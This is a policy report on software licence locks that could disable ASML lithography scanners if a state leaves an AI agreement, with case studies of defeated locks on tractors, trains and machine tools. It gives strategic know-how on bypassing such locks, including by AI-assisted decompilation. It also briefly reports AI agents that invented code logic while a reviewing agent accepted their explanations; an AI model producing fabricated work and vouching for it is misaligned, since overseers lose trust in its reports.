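Shorter licences would leave a withdrawing state with less scanner time, but they would also make every other customer more dependent on ASML. An expired licence would stop a scanner whether ASML had refused to renew it or had been unable to because its computers had failed. The table assumes a state that is keeping to the agreement and has 300 scanners, with each licence renewed on its last day.

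| Licence length | Average run after withdrawal | Longest run after withdrawal | Compliant scanners stopped by a one-week vendor outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 365 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 23 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 70 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 300 |

ASML says a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, the outage would cost this fleet's owners about €235 million by the end of the week with 90-day licences and €3 billion with seven-day licences.

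ASML could reduce the danger by renewing licences early, at times it chose. If it renewed each L-day licence when g days were left, an outage shorter than g days would not stop any scanners. After a withdrawal, scanners would then run for an average of (L + g) / 2 days. With a 90-day licence and a 14-day margin, that is 52 days, compared with 45 without the margin. A 30-day licence with the same margin would shorten the average to 22 days, but ASML would have to renew it about every 16 days. Such adjustments can only achieve so much, because any margin that keeps compliant fabs running through an outage also lets the withdrawing state's scanners run for at least that long.

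Ordinary technical faults would rarely use up a two-week margin. PDF Solutions puts the availability of the secureWISE server at 99.904%, which implies a little over eight hours of downtime a year, and a vendor could deliver licences by hand if the network failed. Smaller accidents would still happen. Kawada and Kawakami, in *Substrate processing device*, seek to patent a way of restoring the licence information on a wafer-processing machine after its licence key has been damaged, so this kind of lock-out is familiar enough in the industry that someone wants a remedy. Commercial disputes could also cause lock-outs. KLA's terms let the company end a licence if a customer fails to make up a missed payment within ten days of a written request. Fabs would want a firm promise that a treaty lock would never be used to collect a debt.

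A deliberate attack would be more serious, and how serious depends on what the system allows ASML to do. If ASML can only issue renewals, an attacker who broke into its key server could block them, much as an outage would, but the fabs' existing licences would give ASML time to recover. If ASML can also cancel licences or send stop commands, the attacker could halt every connected scanner within minutes, but not those of a state that had left the agreement and disconnected its fabs. A direct stop command would therefore be most dangerous to the customers it was never meant for. Little would be lost by leaving it out of the design, since a withdrawing state could block it anyway.

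PDF Solutions, which operates the remote-access system, claims 20 years without a breach in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*. But attackers would have far more reason to break in if the same route could stop much of the world's chip production. Alan Weber of PDF Solutions argues in *Building a Safer, More Connected Semiconductor Ecosystem* that one central platform gives attackers fewer openings than the dozens of separate links it replaces. That is plausible, but a successful attack on a central platform could also reach many more fabs. Attackers also have other ways in, such as service laptops, which SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* includes among the digital systems around a machine that need protection.

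A state planning to leave might prefer to steal the key that ASML uses to sign licences. It could then write valid licences for its own scanners, and nothing would appear wrong until it withdrew and the scanners kept running. If ASML learned of the theft, it could change the key, but each scanner would need a software update to reject licences signed with the old one, and the state that stole the key would refuse to install it.

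## How vendor locks on tractors, trains and machine tools have held up

No vendor is publicly known to have locked a lithography scanner against its owner's wishes, so evidence on how well such a lock would hold has to come from other machines, and the best-documented cases are tractors, trains and machine tools. Most of the people who attacked those locks were repairers and hobbyists with small budgets, which makes their successes more worrying for anyone hoping to lock a government, with far more resources, out of its own fabs.

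### A remote lock that stopped thieves

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership. According to *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, they stole 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The troops took some to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the machines' GPS revealed their position. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters because they had been locked remotely. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, reports that the dealer, Agrotek, locked them.

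This is the closest public parallel to the shutdown that Bloomberg's sources described for Taiwan, and it had the same advantage in that the rightful owner wanted the machines to stop. The thieves had also left the machines able to receive a shutdown command, perhaps because they didn't know that anyone could send one. A state withdrawing from an AI agreement is unlikely to leave its machines reachable in this way.

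The account comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol. When CNN published it, the harvesters were at a farm near Grozny, and the contact believed that the thieves had found "consultants in Russia" to bypass the lock. No later public report establishes whether they succeeded. The lock held for some weeks and may have held permanently. The contact pointed out that even if it did, the thieves could make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

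### Farmers and hackers against Deere's repair locks

The locks that American farmers complain about restrict repairs rather than disabling a working tractor. Many repairs need software that Deere long reserved for its dealers, so a farmer whose machine breaks down at harvest has to wait for a dealer's technician. By 2017 some farmers had turned instead to cracked versions of the firmware, the software built into the machine. Vice's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware* described a trade in it on paid, invitation-only forums. A reporter for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, got into one by paying $25 for a dummy diagnostic part and receiving a joining code in its place. The forum had dozens of threads from farmers desperate to fix or modify their tractors, and much of the software came from Poland and Ukraine.

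These farmers didn't need to know how to break a lock. Somebody else had already broken it, on a machine that Deere sells in large numbers, and could sell the result to many farmers. The farmers still ran some risk. John Deere's *Supporting Our Customers' Right to Safely Repair Their Equipment* opposes changes to embedded software, citing safety, emissions rules, warranties and resale value. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but a farmer who installed unofficial firmware and then had an engine problem probably couldn't expect much help from the dealer.

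A more public defeat came in August 2022 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. A hacker known as Sick Codes, who had never been inside a tractor, demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past the maker's restrictions) for the touchscreen console in Deere's machines and used it to run a tractor-themed version of the video game *Doom*. In an interview with Jarvis in *Q & A*, the hacker described buying the console on eBay for about $7,000, getting past the dealer login with help from someone in Brazil, and working through about 15 rounds of trial and error on the hardware. The first break-in took "a while", but repeating it would take about an hour.

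The gap between the first attempt and the second matters a good deal for a fleet of scanners. So does Deere's use of the same display in its tractors and harvesters, which Sick Codes gave as a reason for targeting it.

Deere replied that the demonstration had put no customer's equipment or data at risk. It also conceded that any researcher with "unfettered physical access and time" can eventually interfere with any manufacturer's device. A fab has that kind of access to its scanners, and how much time it has depends on the other parties to the agreement.

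The jailbreak was narrower than the headlines suggested. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* points out that Sick Codes worked on consoles in a lab, detached from any tractor, and that putting new software on a working combine would take much more effort. iFixit campaigns for the right to repair and had a strong reason to promote the jailbreak, so its caution is more credible. But a state whose scanners had stopped would need only to run the existing software without the vendor's permission, which is a more modest goal than writing new software.

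Sick Codes also told Jarvis about working with other hackers in 2021 to break into Deere's central computer systems, where they obtained customer data and sign-in tokens. A state might try a similar break-in to steal ASML's licence-signing key.

### What repair law now requires

Lawsuits have also forced Deere to loosen its locks, though they took years. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and several states accused the company of monopolising repairs by keeping its full repair software for dealers. They announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers by the end of the year, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). The order lasts ten years and covers future repair tools once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have them, so Deere cannot simply move its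 restrictions into the next version.

The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the settlement will give owners, among other resources, the ability to reprogram and reinstall embedded software, and to do so offline from 31 December. A vendor has much less control over a machine once its owner can reload the software without contacting anyone. The settlement still needed a court's final approval when the Center described it.

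A separate class action that farmers began in 2022 produced a weaker deal. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Deere agreed in April 2026 to provide digital repair tools for ten years, with "no finding of wrongdoing". Deere would also pay $99 million to a class that Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) puts at more than 200,000 members. Farm Action, which campaigns for farmers, still called the settlement "proposed" in September and gave 31 December as the deadline for claims. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports an estimate of about $395 per farmer, less than the cost of one dealer service call for a typical 500-acre farm. One plaintiff has formally objected.

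Copyright law is the other legal obstacle to breaking a lock. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. One covers diagnosis, repair and lawful modification of farm vehicles, but The Security Ledger's *Hobbled by DMCA, Farmers are jail breaking Tractors* (2017) noted that nobody had settled whether it lets a farmer download software that someone else has cracked.

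In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions until October 2030, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The remaining one, for repairing medical devices, drew enough opposition to need a full review. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists repair exemptions for vehicles, boats, consumer devices and shops' food-preparation equipment, but none for industrial machines in general. An American fab that broke a scanner's lock to repair the machine would therefore have no obvious repair exemption to rely on.

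Repair law would not restrain a withdrawing state, which could tell its engineers to bypass the lock, but it matters more to the countries that stay in the agreement. A treaty lock that only ASML could release would give the vendor the kind of control that the FTC spent a year and a half trying to take from Deere. Governments that wanted such a lock might have to exempt it from their competition and repair rules, and they would have to explain to chipmakers why they can't reload a scanner's software when farmers can reload a tractor's.

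### Trains that stopped in a rival's workshop

The Deere cases mostly concern functions that owners couldn't use, but in Poland software locks stopped whole trains. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag for a regional operator, the Lower Silesian Railway. Two trains were stuck in the workshop. According to the rail news site RAILTARGET, SPS tried to tow one out of the way with a working train, which also stopped as soon as the crew coupled them. Another Impuls stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin.

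With more than half its trains out of service, the railway had to rewrite its timetable and find replacements. Newag blamed a "safety system", which appeared nowhere in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers.

Dragon Sector found software locks in Newag's trains that Newag's customers did not know about. According to Boing Boing's *Polish hackers successfully bypass manufacturer's bricking of trains* (2023), the software locked a train if an outside mechanic serviced it or if it stood still too long. Dragon Sector also reported locks tied to a train's location. Newag denies disabling the trains, but 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* says there is ample evidence that it did.

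Specialists got past the locks quickly. Newag was publicly defending its safety system in July, and the railway had its trains running again in August, according to the trade site Railway Supply. Dragon Sector had physical access to the trains and a client that was losing money every day, but no help from the manufacturer.

The group also got the trains moving without altering their software. In a statement quoted by Railway Technology, it insisted that every train still ran Newag's original code, and Newag later admitted this, according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*. This matters for lithography scanners because the usual defence against tampering is signed firmware, which the hardware accepts only with the vendor's cryptographic signature. That check blocks altered software, so it would not have stopped hackers who altered none. If the vendor's technicians can release a lock, an attacker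 may find it easier to use the same release mechanism than to remove the lock.

Dragon Sector added that nobody can update an Impuls train's software over the internet or a mobile network. Newag therefore had no quick way to lock the trains again once they were running.

Locks on trains can also misfire. Railway Supply reports that in the West Pomeranian region, trains that had not yet gone for repair also began to fail. A rule that locks a machine after a long standstill cannot distinguish a train in a rival's workshop from one that is merely parked. Nikon's patented check on how long a scanner has been switched off relies on the same kind of inference.

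The legal dispute has lasted far longer than the repair. Newag demanded that the railway take the repaired trains out of service, claiming that hackers had made them unsafe. It then sued both SPS and individual members of Dragon Sector. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* describes two cases, one for $1.7 million and one for $1.36 million. A copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova, in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, report that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' downtime and that Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter. Lawsuits like these might deter a small repair shop, but they would matter little to engineers protected by their own government.

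### Machine tools in Russia

Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts to fine tolerances, should be the best comparison for scanners, but much less is public about their locks than about those on tractors and trains. They are expensive factory equipment, arms makers need them, and the Russian government has been determined to keep some of them running since 2022.

In a reply to allegations about Russia, the German-Japanese manufacturer DMG Mori (2024) said it was fitting more of its machines with devices that prevent their use after an unauthorised move. These would make it harder for a dealer to buy a machine in one country and secretly ship it to a weapons factory in another.

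DMG Mori said in a press release that it had supplied no machines or components to Russia after 24 February 2022 and had cut every outside IT link to its operations there "to make it impossible to continue local operations". In the same release, the company acknowledged that machines already in Russia had very probably been removed from its facilities without management's consent.

In September 2023 the Russian news agency Agentstvo found that DMG Mori had kept its factory in Ulyanovsk and was still doing business with makers of military hardware, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Media*. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency put the company on its list of war sponsors that month (NACP, *International sponsors of war*, 2023). Nine months later the German broadcaster MDR found that the company's machines were apparently still being traded in Russia (Grothe, *Machines from German company apparently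 still traded in Russia*, 2024). DMG Mori denies any part in illegal exports but says it cannot rule out that third parties delivered machines or parts.

By then President Vladimir Putin had signed an order putting the Ulyanovsk plant under the temporary management of a federal agency, according to Leave Russia, a site that tracks foreign companies' exits. The site also reports that former DMG Mori employees supply machine tools to Russian defence firms. The people a vendor has trained remain in the country with their expertise after it cuts the data link.

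The investigators were following sales and ownership, so their findings do not establish how many of the machines had relocation devices, whether any device locked a machine, or whether anyone defeated one. A relocation lock would not have affected a machine that stayed where DMG Mori had installed it. There is also no well-documented public case of a lock from Siemens, Heidenhain or Fanuc, whose controllers run many high-end tools, holding or failing in Russia after 2022.

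### The cases compared

| Case | What the lock did | Who attacked it | Time | Skills and access | What stayed broken or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deere machines from Melitopol, 2022 | Stopped harvesters from starting | "Consultants in Russia", reportedly | Held for weeks; outcome unknown | Possession of the machines | Machines idle when last reported |
| Farmers' Deere tractors, 2017 | Reserved repair functions for dealers | Crackers in Eastern Europe, who sold to farmers | Unknown for the first crack; ready-made for buyers | Expertise for the crackers; forum access for buyers | Risk to warranty and resale value; legal doubts |
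| Deere console at DEF CON, 2022 | Kept control of the software with Deere and its dealers | Sick Codes, with a helper in Brazil | "A while" at first, then about an hour | Hardware skills and a $7,000 console | No demonstration on a working tractor |
| Newag Impuls trains, 2022 | Stopped whole trains | Dragon Sector, for SPS | Trains running again within months | Specialist hackers with access to the trains | Lawsuits against the repairers |
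| DMG Mori machine tools, since 2022 | Blocks use after an unauthorised move | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; former staff remain in Russia | Whether machines in Russia had the lock |

In every confirmed case, the people who beat a lock had physical possession of the machine or its computer. They could keep trying after failed attempts, and the vendor could not intervene. Large numbers of identical machines also helped, because they made a single solution worth finding and easy to reuse. For Deere's firmware, this created a market in which buyers needed only money. The Newag case shows that a lock can be beaten without such a market if one customer is losing enough money to pay for all the work.

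These cases are not a fair sample of all vendor locks. Hackers present their successes at conferences and campaigners publicise them, but a company that gives up and scraps a locked machine has little reason to report it. Locks in general are therefore probably stronger than the table suggests. But some successful attacks also stay secret. A Russian arms factory that had unlocked a German machine tool would keep quiet about it, and attackers of that kind most resemble a state withdrawing from the agreement.

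### What carries over to scanners

A withdrawing state would have fuller physical possession than anyone in these cases, because the scanners would be in its own fabs, among people who had run them for years. It also would not need a market for bypass tools, because a government can pay one team to develop a bypass and give it to every fab.

The small number of scanners is a less certain advantage for a lock. Jarvis noted that Deere wanted to connect 1.5 million machines to its online service. A hobbyist could buy a console on eBay and risk ruining it. China has hundreds of immersion scanners, of several models, and any that engineers took out of production for experiments would stop printing chips. The engineers might avoid some of that lost production by working on spare control computers, much as Sick Codes worked on a console without a tractor. A method that succeeded on one scanner would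 probably work on others of the same model, unless each machine's lock needed a separate solution.

A treaty lock could also be much stronger than the ones that failed. Deere was trying to control repairs, Newag's locks depended partly on secrecy, and neither company was designing against a government. The parties to an AI agreement could negotiate a lock openly, let each other's experts attack it for a year, and build it into tamper-resistant hardware. The tractor and train cases are therefore weak evidence about the strongest lock ASML could make, though they do suggest that adapting a lock it already uses commercially would be risky.

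The Polish trains were in working order, so they went back to carrying passengers once the lock was removed. But an unlocked scanner would still need parts and maintenance that the vendor had stopped providing, and if the shutdown had also erased its calibration data, it would turn on but print badly.

Time matters most for deterrence, and here a rough calculation helps. Suppose again that each scanner has a licence of L days, that renewal dates are spread evenly, and that the state starts work on the lock when it withdraws. If its engineers find a solution after T days and can apply it to the whole fleet at once, the production lost by then, in days of full-fleet output, is:

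lost output = T² / 2L, if T is no longer than L

lost output = T − L / 2, if T is longer than L

If licences lasted 90 days and the state took 60 days to defeat the lock, roughly the pace that the Polish trains suggest, it would lose 20 days of output. If the work took a year, the state would lose 320 days. It could also set a team to work on one scanner while still a member, and if the team finished before the first licence expired, the fleet would lose no output.

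## How hard a scanner's software locks would be to defeat

The amount of output a withdrawing state loses to a lock depends mainly on how long its engineers take to defeat it, which depends on what they need the software to do. Getting a locked scanner to run again is the easiest task. Keeping its software working as engineers replace worn parts is harder, and writing new software is much harder than that. A state in a hurry for AI chips would need its scanners running at once and new parts later, but it might never need new software.

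### Restarting a locked scanner

A licence lock leaves the scanner's optics, stages and control software in place. To restart the machine, the state would have to satisfy the lock or alter the software to skip the licence check. It could satisfy the lock with ASML's licence-signing key or with whatever release procedure ASML's engineers use. Neither method requires source code, though readable code would make the lock much easier to find.

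Signed firmware is a defence against altered software. Before releasing a program, the vendor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the program, and signs the hash with a private key. The machine's hardware holds the matching public key and checks the result:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the program)

run the program only if Verify(public key, hash of the program, signature) succeeds

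Engineers who extracted the public key from a scanner could not use it to create signatures. To defeat the lock, they would need the private key, a flaw in the cryptography or in the program that checks signatures, or control of the hardware that runs that program. A state that withdrew from the agreement would have that hardware in its own fabs.

A scanner contains a lot of hardware to protect. Zhang and Huang (2024), of the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, describe a lithography control system as dozens of networked microprocessors with hundreds of actuators and hundreds of thousands of sensors. If only some of those processors check that their firmware is signed, engineers trying to defeat the locks might get in through the others. If all of them do, the engineers have more checks to defeat and more chances to ruin a controller they can't replace. ASML does not appear to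 have said publicly whether its scanners use signed firmware. Signature checks normally start in a chip designed for the purpose, so ASML could not fully add them to an older scanner through a software update.

The restarted scanner would also need its own calibration data, which records how that machine deviates from its design. Data from another scanner of the same model would not work. If the lock erased the data, the state would have to restore a copy or measure the deviations again. It could make copies before leaving the agreement, but they would become less accurate as the machine aged.

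### Keeping the software working as parts change

Engineers have to recalibrate a scanner after replacing a part, because the new part never behaves exactly like the old one. *Model-Driven Production Software Development for Calibration at ASML* (van Wijk and van Heijningen) says that scanners need many calibrations and that ASML puts dedicated applications on the machine to carry them out throughout its life. A withdrawing state would therefore probably already have the calibration programs. It might not have permission to run all of them, although customers who do some of their own maintenance must have some access.

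The existing control software should work with a genuine ASML part. A substitute part might respond at a different speed or send its readings in a different format, and the engineers would then have to change the software. They would need to bypass any signature check and understand the code that interacts with the part, whereas a simple restart might not require understanding that code.

Gilli and colleagues argue that owning a machine doesn't provide the experience needed to maintain it, which matters because small errors in temperature, vibration or synchronisation can spoil the chips. Their argument concerns EUV scanners, but Chinese fabs have run immersion scanners for years and would start with much more of that experience.

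Even ASML finds some software faults hard to trace. Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, quotes Kostas Triantafyllidis of the research institute ESI as saying that ASML's support team works on the whole system and doesn't know the software intimately, so performance problems caused by software take longer to reach the right people. A state that withdrew from the agreement would have to trace such faults without the people who wrote the code.

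### Rewriting the software

ASML has been developing its embedded software, the code that steers the machine, for 30 years. A replacement would have to produce the right commands at the right moment. ASML's Twinscan machines measure one wafer while exposing another, as Roos explains in *Clearing the critical software path*. A late calculation affects the focus of the lens and the alignment of successive layers, according to Bits&Chips (2021), so a replacement program could be logically correct and still print bad chips.

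Mistakes could also damage the machine. The two stages that carry the wafers have to swap places, and an ASML engineer says in Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme* that preventing collisions between them takes a lot of firmware.

Even a full reconstruction of the source code might be awkward to work with. ASML increasingly uses model-driven engineering, in which engineers describe the behaviour they want in a model and tools generate code from it. Someone who reconstructed the code would have the generated code but not the models that ASML's engineers edit.

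A state that wanted permanent independence from ASML might accept all this work, but for a breakout, keeping ASML's software and removing the lock would be far quicker.

### What the known leaks could have supplied

The largest known theft of ASML's source code involved software that doesn't control scanners. In 2014 a former ASML engineer, Zongchang Yu, founded two linked companies, Xtal in Silicon Valley and Dongfang Jingyuan Electron in Beijing. According to Bloomberg, an ASML employee who moved to Xtal took all 2 million lines of ASML's optical proximity correction software. ASML's forensic experts testified that the employee had put part of it on a server that about 30 engineers at the two companies could use.

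Optical proximity correction adjusts the pattern on a mask so that the printed circuit comes out in the right shape. The stolen code could help a state design masks, but it would be of little use for unlocking a scanner.

The case is better evidence of how much time stolen code can save. Xtal took two years to replicate technology that ASML said had taken it ten years and $100 million to develop. In 2019 a Californian court awarded ASML $845 million, mostly for the research costs that Xtal had saved. Xtal was bankrupt, however, and ASML (2019) expected to collect none of the award. ASML had an interest in stressing those savings, and Xtal's lawyer denied that the company had ever used the stolen code.

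A theft that ASML disclosed in February 2023 may be more relevant. The Taipei Times reported that an employee in China had taken data from Teamcenter, a repository where ASML keeps technical information about its machines. ASML judged that the theft was not material to its business. The Dutch newspaper NRC later found that the employee had gone to work for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former ASML Employee Took Stolen Company Secrets to Huawei, Says Report*. Nobody has published a list of the files' contents. Drawings and specifications from such a repository could help engineers adapt the software to substitute parts, but ASML would be unlikely to keep signing keys there.

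The most recent conviction concerns Russia. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced German Aksenov, a former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and illegal technical assistance, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). Aksenov had shared files about chip manufacturing through Google Drive and Telegram. The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *Netherlands* (2025). Prosecutors said he had also been in contact with the FSB, Russia's security service, according to IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026). Files like these might help someone run a production line, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they would help anyone defeat a scanner's software lock.

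No publicly known theft has involved the source code of ASML's control software or its signing keys. But an intelligence service that had stolen either would have strong reasons to hide it, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that neither has been stolen.

### What AI can now rebuild

A state that has a scanner also has a copy of its control software, but only as machine code, which is very hard for people to read. Decompilation, turning machine code back into source code, used to be slow work for specialists, but in 2026 AI agents made it much faster.

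Video games are the best-documented example. On 15 October the administrator of decomp.dev, a site for people who rebuild the source code of games, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. The newest models are much better at reverse engineering than those just before them. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures cited by Popular AI (2026) in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*.

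Games are well suited to decompilation by AI agents because the result can be checked automatically. The agent writes source code, compiles it and compares the output with the original program. If every byte matches, the code is right. The agent can repeat the process for hours without human review. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of the recent successes also built on five or six years of work by volunteers.

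Agents do much worse without such a check. The programmer Maurice Heumann spent three months using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of it, and the game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. But the code was "semantically wrong" because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts (Heumann 2026, *500+ Billion Tokens Later*). Another agent was reviewing the work, but it tended to accept the explanations in the first agents' comments. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. In the end 83% of the functions matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

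Much of this should also apply to reading a scanner's software. If the state could extract the compiled code and obtain the right compiler, its agents could check their reconstruction on ordinary computers without printing any wafers. They would need to reconstruct only enough of the software to understand the lock. Estimates of how long a lock would last are therefore likely to be too high if they are based on the pace of human hackers before 2026.

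### When the check is overlay on a wafer

Matching the original program is useful only when the engineers want a copy. If they change the software to work with a substitute part, the new version is meant to differ, so they have to test whether the scanner still prints well, and the decisive test is overlay.

Engineers measure overlay by printing a layer on a wafer that already has one and checking how far apart the marks in the two layers are. If a test takes two hours, including developing and measuring the wafer, and comparing two compiled programs takes ten seconds, one scanner could run 12 tests a day while one computer could run 8,640 comparisons. The state could test on ten scanners at once, but that would take about 3% of a 300-scanner fleet out of production.

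The cause of a bad result would also be hard to identify. A two-nanometre overlay error might come from the new code, the new part, the lens temperature or a distorted wafer. Like Heumann's game after its first month, a scanner with faulty software might start up, load wafers and appear to run normally while making chips that don't work.

Agents also learn by experimenting with the original program. In ProgramBench, a test that Meta released in May 2026, agents must rebuild programs that they can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that the agents in Meta's study spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program. Probing a program takes almost no resources, but each experiment on a scanner takes machine time, and agents can't probe a locked scanner at all.

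The state could avoid some of the wafer tests by recording the inputs and outputs of healthy scanners before it withdrew, then checking whether its new code gave the same outputs. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, used this kind of comparison to check AI translations of old business programs into Java, and the outputs matched in every accepted test. But the programs had between 430 and 4,114 lines, and none controlled a machine. In a scanner, each command changes what the sensors measure next. Once the new code issued a slightly different command, the rest of the recording would no longer apply, and the engineers would need an accurate simulator of the machine or the machine itself.

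AI helps most with bypassing the locks, which is the task that matters most in a breakout. A bypass changes little or none of the code that positions the wafer, so engineers could confirm that it works with a few test wafers. Testing substitute parts and new control software would take many more.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

AI might also defeat a lock by breaking the mathematics behind its signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards institute, which rely on different mathematics.

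The effect of this on signed firmware is unknown, because neither the affected algorithms nor the ones ASML uses, if it signs its software, are public. If ASML uses an affected algorithm, a state that found the weakness could forge licences or updates without opening a scanner; otherwise, the discovery makes no difference to the lock.

ASML could use post-quantum signatures to guard against forgery by quantum computers, and the parties to an agreement should require them from the day the lock is installed.

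### How ASML could build a stronger lock

The weakest kind of lock checks the licence and then runs the usual software, so anyone who bypasses the check has a working scanner. ASML could instead withhold something the scanner needs unless the licence is valid. For example, it could encrypt each machine's calibration data and store the key in a tamper-resistant chip that releases the key only under a valid licence and erases it if someone opens the chip. Bypassing the check would then leave the scanner uncalibrated.

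This design has a gap, because the scanner has to decrypt the data to use it, and engineers could copy the decrypted data while the licence was still valid. To close the gap, the chip would have to perform some of the calculations itself and never release the data. ASML could also give every scanner a different key, so that a key extracted from one would not unlock the others.

Another defence is to keep some of the software outside the fab, because AI agents can't decompile a program that the state has never possessed. ASML could not do this with the fastest control functions, though. A signal through optical fibre would take about 90 milliseconds to travel from ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven to Shanghai and back, and in that time the stage in ASML's newest scanner checks its position about 1,800 times.

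Slower functions are better candidates for moving off the machine. ASML's *Byte-sized engineering* distinguishes the embedded software that steers the machine from application software for jobs such as calibration and diagnostics. If ASML moved some of the calibration calculations to its own servers, a state that disconnected its scanners would lose access to those calculations. The scanners would keep printing with their last settings until they drifted too far out of alignment. This method would disable scanners more slowly than an expiring licence but would be harder to defeat, because the state's engineers would have to work out the missing calculations from old results. Fabs that kept to the agreement would have to send ASML more of their data and rely on its servers.

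Withholding mask-correction software, which already runs outside the scanner, would probably achieve less against China, because Xtal's sister company, Dongfang, holds a Chinese patent covering such software.

Adding any of these defences to scanners that are already installed would require new hardware or substantially changed software. As with a simple licence lock, ASML would have to make these changes before the state decided to leave the agreement.

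### How long a bypass might take

The ranges below are judgements, since nobody has publicly tested a lock on a scanner. They are for a capable state that starts work on the locks the day it leaves the agreement, with current AI models and full access to its immersion scanners but no stolen keys. The last column applies the earlier formulas to a fleet with 90-day licences and staggered renewal dates.

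| Task | Likely time | Full-fleet output lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Restart scanners with a lock in ordinary software | 2 weeks to 4 months | 1 to 75 days |
| Restart scanners with a negotiated lock in tamper-resistant hardware | 6 months to 2 years | 135 to 685 days |
| Adapt the software to a major substitute part, once the part exists | 3 to 18 months | Depends on when the old part fails |
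| Rewrite the control software | 2 to 5 years | Not needed for a breakout |

The range for an ordinary lock is based partly on the Polish trains, which a small group of hackers got running within months and without modern AI. Scanners are more complicated, but a government could assign hundreds of people to the work. The range for tamper-resistant hardware is much less certain. A single design flaw or stolen key could cut the time needed to weeks, while a lock that performed essential calculations inside a well-made chip might last longer than two years.

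Separate keys would add to the delay, because a solution for one scanner would not immediately free the rest. If the first scanner took T days to unlock, with T at least as long as the licence, and the others followed at an even rate over another R days, the loss would be:

lost output = T + R / 2 − L / 2

If the first scanner took 180 days and each of the other 299 then needed five days' work from one of ten teams, R would be about 150 days, and the state would lose 210 days of output instead of 135.

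## What happens when updates, parts and engineers stop

A state that removed every software lock from its scanners would still have to maintain them without ASML. Denying service takes effect only as parts wear out and faults go unrepaired, which would happen much more slowly with immersion scanners than with EUV scanners.

Ending servicing would stop many kinds of work. The MATCH Act, the US bill to end servicing in China, defines it to include installation, calibration, repair, fault diagnosis, software and firmware upgrades, training and help with adjusting the production process, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

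### Parts that wear out in an immersion scanner

An immersion scanner gets its light from an argon fluoride laser. Every pulse wears the laser's gas chamber and optics, so engineers schedule maintenance by counting pulses. ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer (2017), put the interval between services for its earlier immersion lasers at 30 billion pulses, or seven to eight months in a busy fab. A redesigned chamber extended this to 40 billion, which would take nine to eleven months at the same pace. Engineers replace several parts at each service to avoid stopping the machine repeatedly. Cymer (2020) announced a newer laser, for ASML's NXT:2050i scanner, that lets busy fabs run for about a year between scheduled services.

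Most of China's scanners are older than that model. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that Chinese fabs had acquired about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer and about 45 were older. The estimate counts imports, so some of the machines may no longer be running. Many of the scanners' lasers are probably on the shorter schedules, although fabs in Cymer's service programme could buy the redesigned chamber as an upgrade.

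Lasers wear with each pulse, so a fab that runs its scanners less can make the parts last more months, but it won't get more exposures out of them. Multi-patterning wears the parts out faster. Laser wear therefore limits the number of exposures, much as the exposure-counting licence in Nikon's patent does.

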